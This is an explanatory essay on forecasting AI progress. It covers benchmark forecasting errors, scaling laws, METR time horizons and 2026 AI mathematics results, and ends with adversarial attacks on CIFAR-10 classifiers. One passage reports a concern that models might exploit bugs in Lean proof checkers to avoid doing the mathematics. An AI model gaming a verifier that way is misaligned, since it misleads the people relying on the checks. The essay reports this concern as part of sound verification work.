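New methods cause the largest forecasting errors. The contestants who forecast 12.7% on MATH for 2022 worked from scores that predated Minerva's methods. Google trained Minerva on web pages that kept their mathematical formulas, which earlier datasets had often filtered out, and prompted it to write out its reasoning. Google also had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer, which alone added almost 17 points.

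Reasoning models broke a broader trend in 2024. These models write out long chains of thought before answering, and developers train them with automatic checks of their answers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread with recent additions, examines their effect on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The industry's best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but the change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI coding agents that accelerate research, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got large-scale training of reasoning models working later. The difference matters for forecasts because adopting a method changes the slope once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep raising it.

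A new method may not affect every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on other measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but progress on WeirdML V2 did not. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why the old trend continued on this test.

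Ceilings cause errors in the other direction. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected SWE-bench Verified scores to get close to 90% because scores tend to saturate quickly once they start climbing. But between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's questions are probably faulty, and all the models Epoch AI has tested have together solved only 87% of them. A forecaster can allow for a ceiling L by replacing ln(p/(1 − p)) with ln(p/(L − p)). If L is 90%, the median forecast of 88% amounts to solving 98% of the sound questions, while the actual score of 80.9% amounts to solving 90% of them. The error then grows from 0.55 to 1.6 log-odds. Faulty questions don't explain why scores stopped near 81%, but they made 88% a much bolder forecast than it looked. On RE-Bench, some respondents forecast scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82.

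The tests can also change. OSWorld is updated continuously, and most of its tasks changed in July 2025, so a trend line through its scores connects results from partly different tests.

Forecasters also have to guess which results companies will publish. Some respondents expected laboratories to hold back high scores on Cybench, since strong hacking abilities would bring unwelcome scrutiny. This was one reason the median forecast was 20 points too low. On RE-Bench, the final score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. If so, the median forecast, which seemed accurate, was too low.

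Trend lines usually plot scores against dates, but models improve because companies spend more on computation and learn to use it more efficiently. To predict how a change in spending would affect progress, a forecaster has to know how much each contributed in the past, and estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate almost tenfold.

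Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, which is slightly less than doubling each year. Their experiments covered only the first stage of training and used very little computation by current standards, so they may understate the gains at leading companies.

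Forecasters can also get into the habit of predicting no change. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. On average it takes 50 years for one to occur, and until then, a forecaster who always says 0% has a better record than one who says 2%. Over 50 years with one pandemic, their total penalties under the Brier score are nearly equal, at 0.98 for the forecaster who said 2% and 1.00 for the one who said 0%. Under the log score, the totals are 4.9 and infinity. People who learned to forecast on slow-moving political questions may have acquired this habit without noticing.

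A forecaster who expects breaks like these but can't predict when they will happen has to give a wider range. The AI Digest respondents could also give ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, which is about right, but on revenue only 58% did. This is a weak test of calibration because one unexpected outcome makes many people's ranges wrong at once.

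### Why loss is easier to predict than abilities

Training loss follows a much more regular pattern than benchmark scores. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces the best-known evidence, plots from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. They show loss on unseen text falling as a power law in computation, data and the number of weights. A common form of this scaling law is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the computation used in training. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. The 2020 paper left out E and found an α of about 0.05, so ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A company can therefore estimate the loss of an expensive model from cheap ones before paying for it.

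Loss is regular because it is an average over an enormous number of tokens. A model may learn one skill early and another late, but each affects only a few of the predictions, so the average falls smoothly. A test of a single skill has no such averaging. Suppose an answer counts as right only if all 30 of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others. The model's accuracy is then q^30, which rises from 4% to 21% to 74% as q rises from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99.

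In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many abilities, including some kinds of arithmetic, that were practically absent in smaller models but clearly present in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the choice of scoring rule. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, scores improved gradually with model size. But a nearly correct sum is of little use to someone who needs the correct one, so usefulness can still jump even if the model improves smoothly. Forecasters therefore need a way to predict the score people care about from the measure that improves smoothly.

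In the 30-token example, taking logarithms gives −ln(accuracy) = 30 × (−ln q), where −ln q is the loss per token. If that loss follows a power law with no remainder, so does −ln(accuracy). *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law in the training budget describes log accuracy on several popular benchmarks if the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed. This law also extrapolated better than an earlier approach. Accuracy that follows such a law can still appear to jump suddenly. If −ln(accuracy) starts at 4 and halves at each step, accuracy goes from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%.

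Mathematics and programming tests are harder to predict because a model has to write its own solution, and small models may never succeed. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) uses pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This makes rare successes easier to detect, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The paper compares three ways to predict a model's pass-at-k from models trained with less compute. The methods use training compute, the numbers of weights and training tokens, or the probability a model assigns to a correct reference solution. That probability can rise well before the model starts writing correct solutions itself.

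All of these methods predict the results of pretraining, the long first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. This can change what a model can do without changing its loss much. A company also needs to keep its training recipe roughly constant for its scaling law to hold.

### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen data from OpenAI's own code. It gives log-perplexity, which is the same as average loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

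In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines for METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit and ranges from roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A forecaster who extended the old line at the start of 2026 would have expected one year's progress at the new pace to take about seven years.

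The scaling law relates loss to computation, but OpenAI plotted loss against dates, so the plot doesn't show that the law failed. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used much more computation or got more out of what it used.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have improved further by using computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat but does not claim it is definitely true. It fits the earlier data, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*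 (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. The two lines together average 0.04 to 0.05 a year from 2022 to November 2026, about twice the old pace. If gw is right, extending the steep line through 2027 would be a mistake, as extending the flat line was.

Anthropic's figures suggest that catching up doesn't fully explain why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster that year, though less clearly, according to Techkoll's account of METR's analysis. It had kept falling before 2026, so Anthropic had less catching up to do. The two companies use different test data, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

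Some of the break could also come from the measurement. OpenAI has said that its set of unseen data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was.

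Another objection is that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and the three results correlated strongly.

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would have poorly predicted what OpenAI's models could do. Their pretraining loss hardly changed in 2025, but the company's best ECI score rose from 147.1 for o3 in April to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, according to Epoch AI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which have almost equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, introduced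 the scaling laws described above in a 2020 paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he considers loss an excellent way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but stresses that it leaves out the reinforcement learning stage.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed, as OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a break. As a possible explanation, researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores without much change in loss. Their research note has had less review than METR's reports.

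Ivanov's data give a rough idea of how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't measure. Across 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, a linear formula based on perplexity and release date predicted ECI scores accurately. Among models with the same perplexity, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. We don't know whether the share is similar for the leading companies' closed models.

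### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon measures AI progress in hours of human work, so it has no fixed ceiling at 100%. Researchers record how long skilled people take over each of a set of software tasks and how often a model completes them. They then fit a logistic curve in which the model's chance of success falls with the logarithm of the human time. If a task takes a person time t, the chance is

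p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with one of the method's developers, quotes 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This means that the model has an even chance on tasks that take a person that long. It does not mean that the model can work reliably for almost five hours.

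METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for that. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update that puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

Claude Opus 4.5 provides a simple test of horizon forecasts. In March 2025, METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at about 50 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out nine months after 3.7 Sonnet. The original trend, with the horizon doubling every seven months, predicts about two hours for Opus 4.5, while doubling every three to five months predicts between 2.9 and 6.7 hours. The measured horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes, well within the faster range and more than twice what the original trend predicts.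 METR's report included the faster forecast, but only as a speculative remark.

In April 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected a time horizon of about 3.5 hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year. They seem to have followed the slower trend, because a seven-month doubling time from their starting point of 1.5 hours gives almost the same figure. A doubling time of 3.5 months would give about 8 hours. METR's result for the Mythos preview in May was ahead of even the faster trend, though a single model's result is noisy.

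*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving Opus 4.5 a horizon between about 2 and 11 hours. It is therefore safer to forecast when horizons will have doubled than when they will reach the length of a working day.

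Doubling the horizon does not always require the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made some of the earlier growth look faster than it was. It can't explain the fast growth during 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

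Longer horizons are also harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Once models complete nearly all of the longest tasks in a test set, h depends on extrapolation. Automatic tests can also overstate a model's usefulness. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

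### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting programs now do about as well as skilled people on general questions, but they avoid only some of these errors. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament, including first. Their main advantage is speed. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take a person a week. It can look up historical frequencies for almost every part of a question, where people often rely on intuition.

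A program like this should be good at avoiding stale baselines, since it can check for new results every day and redo its forecast. It has to search for those results because a model's training data ends months before anyone uses it. Its searches will miss some, since agents can't read some web pages that people can. It can also spend longer than most people would looking for faulty questions and other limits on benchmark scores. But it has no better access than human forecasters to companies' unpublished scores or spending plans.

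New methods are the hardest thing to forecast. About half of ForecastBench's questions come automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, so a good score is mostly evidence of skill at extending past patterns. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argues that people forecasting AI often don't consider the right hypothesis at all, as when most observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models. Analyzing past scores faster would not have led forecasters to consider reasoning models in 2023.

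De Neufville adds that AI agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, so some developers limit the probabilities their programs can give. A program that never goes below 5% can't lose more than 3.0 on the log score when something unexpected happens, but it takes a small penalty on every question where nothing unexpected happens.

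## Why some hard problems fell quickly

Forecasters made some of their largest errors about mathematics, where AI improved faster than they expected. In March 2021 the best language model solved 6.9% of the school competition problems in the MATH benchmark. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Progress was fast largely because computers can check many mathematical answers, so developers can train a model on the results of its own attempts. But computers could check proofs decades before they could find interesting ones, so other conditions must have mattered too.

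### From school competitions to Olympiad gold

MATH contains 12,500 problems from competitions for American school students. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who released it in 2021, gave each model the text of a problem and had a program compare its final answer with the correct one, so a bad argument that ended in the right answer counted as a success. They also tested a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics, who scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medalist, who scored 90%. Google's Minerva beat the student's score in 2022 with 50.3%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat the medalist's in September 2024 with about 95%.

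Olympiad problems require full proofs. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of that year's six problems, a silver-medal performance. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages, mostly Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

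A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that read the problems in English, kept to the contestants' time limits and wrote ordinary proofs. Both solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's.

### The research results of 2026

Research proofs are harder to grade than competition answers. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by specialists. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, because each problem needs a complete argument in a specialized field. Later that year, companies increasingly published Lean proofs with their results.

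In July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed. Several independent mathematicians verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. On August 1, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's model generated the arguments, and people helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

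OpenAI began training a newer model on August 28. By September 21, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems given to the model (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

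*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the 372 results. OpenAI listed 63% as full solutions, which amount to about 6% of the problems the model attempted, and another 27% as solutions in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, which matters because Lean's kernel would also accept a proof of a slightly different theorem.

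The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If true, it would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to prove it. Claude failed but found a new result on a related question. In October, OpenAI published an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in part of the region where they could lie. Human experts worked through this proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

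Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20, after months of work with Claude. By his account, he chose the overall approach by analogy with a simpler setting, and Claude then far outpaced him on the technical work. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model.

The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Volunteers checked it within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. They had to answer four questions:

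1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a statement that experts had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
4. Is every step valid? Several proof checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof, which kept any malicious code in the original files from affecting them.

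Two of those checkers came with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he built one of them that year because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug to avoid doing the mathematics. He has not seen a model attempt this without being asked to. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

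Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about the limits of computation. Both proofs came with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem compares two ways of adding up products of a matrix's entries. The determinant gives some of the products minus signs, while the permanent adds the same products without them. The minus signs let a computer find the determinant of an n × n matrix in roughly n³ operations. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n.

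### Training with verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check of whether an answer is right. Suppose the problem is to add up all the divisors of 360, for which the answer is 1,170. A common version of the training has four steps:

1. The model writes many solutions, for example 64. They differ because it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed.
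2. A program compares each final answer with 1,170. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make solutions with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

If 16 of the 64 solutions are right, each right one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 7.9 and the others get −0.13 each, so a rare success has a strong influence. If all 64 are right or all 64 are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves some of the time.

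Nobody has to write a model solution, so training can strengthen methods that no person demonstrated. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained in this way without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's success rate on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps.

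Researchers disagree about how much of this is new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way did better than their original versions when each had one try per problem, but the original versions often solved more problems when each had hundreds of tries. This suggests that training mostly taught the models to produce reliably the solutions they could already produce occasionally. That would still be very useful, because users usually want the first answer to be right.

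Lean's kernel can check a formal proof, which removes the need to compare final answers. One of DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad systems learned from whether Lean accepted its attempts. English proofs have no such checker, and OpenAI did not publish how it trained its 2025 Olympiad model.

### Why progress can look stalled and then jump

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

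1 − (1 − p)^k

For the 64 tries in the example above, the chances are:

| Chance of success on one try (p) | Chance of at least one success in 64 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 99.9% |

On a benchmark that allows one try per problem, a model with a 0.01% chance of success and one with a 1% chance both look like failures. But when training uses groups of 64 tries per problem, the first model has a success to learn from in about 1 of every 157 groups, and the second in almost half. A hundredfold improvement can therefore go unnoticed just before training starts to work.

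A simple model shows how long the stall can last. Suppose training adjusts only the log-odds of success on one problem, in steps proportional to how much a small change in the log-odds would raise p, the probability of success. The log-odds then rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), and p rises at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². If p starts at 0.01%, about 99% of the training needed to bring it to 50% happens before it reaches 1%. The stall is shorter in real training because it covers many problems at once, and practice on the easier ones helps with the harder ones.

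The formula also overstates what repetition can do. Tries by the same model aren't independent, so if the model lacks a necessary idea, thousands of tries may all fail in the same way. Repetition also needs a checker that can recognize a correct answer. Without one, a user has 64 answers and doesn't know which to believe. Minerva's developers partly got around this by taking the most common answer, but that fails on problems where the model is usually wrong.

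Outsiders had little warning of progress in research mathematics. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as no closer to solution than a week earlier, which was a fair reading of the published work. About three months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis.

### What else mathematics had in its favor

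Models had a lot of relevant text to learn from, including textbooks, worked competition solutions, research papers and Lean code. Pretraining on such text raises p in the calculation above from near zero. The Riemann proof also drew heavily on earlier human work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

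Attempts at these problems were cheap. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten of its August solutions would cost about $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The October release did give the total number of problems tried, which was 4,000. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert into $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, far less than a drug company would spend testing 4,000 candidate medicines on patients.

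Checking proofs also took less work, because models learned to translate them into Lean, where a program can check them. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. Readers of an ordinary proof still have to look for errors themselves. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Torres describes how readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, but no program could confirm whether it was correct.

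Companies also worked directly on raising benchmark scores. In 2023, OpenAI hired people to label 800,000 steps in models' solutions to MATH problems. To get more training material, it moved 4,500 of the benchmark's 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested only on the other 500. OpenAI disclosed this, and other researchers adopted the 500 as a standard test. Several companies later made Olympiad gold a public goal. A forecaster who assumes that effort will stay constant overlooks that companies spend more on raising a score once it becomes famous.

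### The verifier's law

In July 2025 Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls the verifier's law. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. In his sense, a task is easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is, checks are quick and reliable, and a computer can run many of them at once. He adds that a check should ideally show which of two imperfect solutions is better. Mathematics lacks this last feature, since a single fatal gap makes a proof invalid, but large numbers of easier problems can partly make up for it.

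The law fits the order in which abilities improved. Models first got better at competition answers, then at Lean proofs of Olympiad problems that people had translated into Lean, and then at research results with Lean proofs. English proofs are a partial exception, because models reached gold-medal level on them in 2025 even though experts had to grade them.

A more serious objection is that success can be rare even when it is easy to check. A computer can check a proposed factorization in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two primes, but finding the factors of a 617-digit number is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty. Wei's condition that the task be "possible to solve" excludes such counterexamples, but it also makes the law hard to refute, because people usually learn that a problem is solvable when somebody solves it. The law also doesn't explain the timing. Proof-checking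 programs have existed since around 1970, but they did little to help AI find proofs until language models could produce an occasional correct one. The law is more useful as a condition for this kind of training than as a forecast of when a problem will be solved.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a broader explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers find this bitter because their expertise matters less than they had hoped. His examples include chess and Go, in which search and learning overtook programs built on expert knowledge.

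The Olympiad results follow this pattern. In 2024, DeepMind needed one system for geometry and another for the remaining problems. By 2025, a general language model could solve both kinds of problem.

The best objection is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human mathematics, so their success hardly shows that human knowledge is dispensable. Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson, because they depend on human text and could run out of it. Alpöge also chose the approach using the kind of expert knowledge that Sutton advises researchers not to rely on. OpenAI's October results are better evidence for Sutton's lesson, since most of them came from one prompt without expert guidance, though people still chose the problems.

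The lesson also gives no way to choose which general method to scale. In 2021 the obvious candidate was giving language models more weights, which would have been a poor choice for MATH.

### Whether scale alone would have been enough

When Hendrycks and colleagues released the MATH benchmark, they considered whether larger models alone would solve it. Their fine-tuned models' accuracy rose only from 5.4% to 6.9% as the number of weights grew fifteenfold, from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion. At that rate, about 1.3 percentage points per tenfold increase, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, which gives their estimate of about 10³⁵ weights. They concluded that progress would probably need new algorithms. Extrapolating in log-odds instead gives about 10¹⁹ weights, which is still far too many to be practical.

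Minerva passed 40% the next year with 540 billion weights. Its developers built it from PaLM, a general model of the same size that scored only 8.8% in their tests. Extra training on mathematical text raised the score to 33.6%, and taking the most common answer from repeated attempts raised it past 40%. A version of Minerva with only 8 billion weights scored 14.1%, better than the largest PaLM.

Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that adding weights would not be enough, but they overestimated how much else would have to change. They expected the field to need new algorithms, but the first big gains came from better data and repeated sampling, which developers could add to existing models within months. Training with verifiable rewards, which made models much better still, was closer to the new algorithms they expected, though the underlying learning method dates from the early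 1990s. In 2025 DeepSeek released a model that solved 84% of the 500-problem version of MATH. It had 1.5 billion weights, the same number as the model that had scored 6.9%, but the newer model had learned from far more text and from solutions written by a much larger model.

### Solving a benchmark and having the ability

For a while, high scores on MATH overstated models' mathematical reasoning. In early 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues changed MATH problems so that the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the changed problems than on the originals. That March, Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the US Mathematical Olympiad problems within hours of the contest. These models did well on competitions that ask only for a final answer, but this one required proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and all the others scored below 5%. The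 training described above could easily have produced this gap, because it rewards a right answer regardless of how the model reached it.

Four months later, models were writing gold-medal proofs. Their earlier scores had overstated their ability, but that gap was a poor guide to how long the ability would take to develop. By late 2026, models had proved theorems that no person had managed to prove, so memorized questions can't explain their success.

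It is less clear how much of a mathematician's work a proof represents. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally had the idea, took responsibility for errors and could answer questions about the argument. The Riemann proof separates these roles. One expert wrote to the magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

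Understanding of the proof has lagged behind its verification, though AI is helping people understand it too. Rubinstein used three companies' models to write a 265-page guide to the argument. As of November 22, the guide still relied on thirteen steps that it did not prove. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within a week of the release, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

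## Problems that stayed hard, and whether this could be foreseen

One of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's 2021 contest measures whether a model still recognizes an image after somebody has altered it to mislead the model. Scores on that benchmark hardly improved while scores on MATH went from 6.9% to 50.3%. Self-driving cars are a better-known case of slow progress, because several companies promised them by dates that passed years ago. In both cases, systems soon worked most of the time, but making them work nearly all of the time took far longer, which a careful forecaster might have foreseen.

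### Images altered to fool a classifier

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Ordinary classifiers do well on the test, and the best one labels 99.5% of the images correctly. Robust accuracy is a much stricter measure that counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every permitted alteration. The usual rule allows an attacker to change each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice.

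An attacker changes an image to raise the loss that the model was trained to lower, without changing the model's weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the standard method. The attacker starts from a small random change and calculates, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker then moves every number slightly in that direction, trims any change larger than 8 steps, and repeats. This works extremely well against ordinary networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

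Nobody can try every permitted alteration, so researchers run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the model on more images. A score can therefore fall years after publication. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted and fully or partly broke seven.

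The main defense that has held up is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and train the model on the altered versions. Each training step takes nine times the usual computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. The model also becomes less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models score an average of 12 percentage points below the best undefended model on these images. The most robust of the 98 classifies 93.6% of images correctly when they are unaltered and 75.28% when they are attacked.

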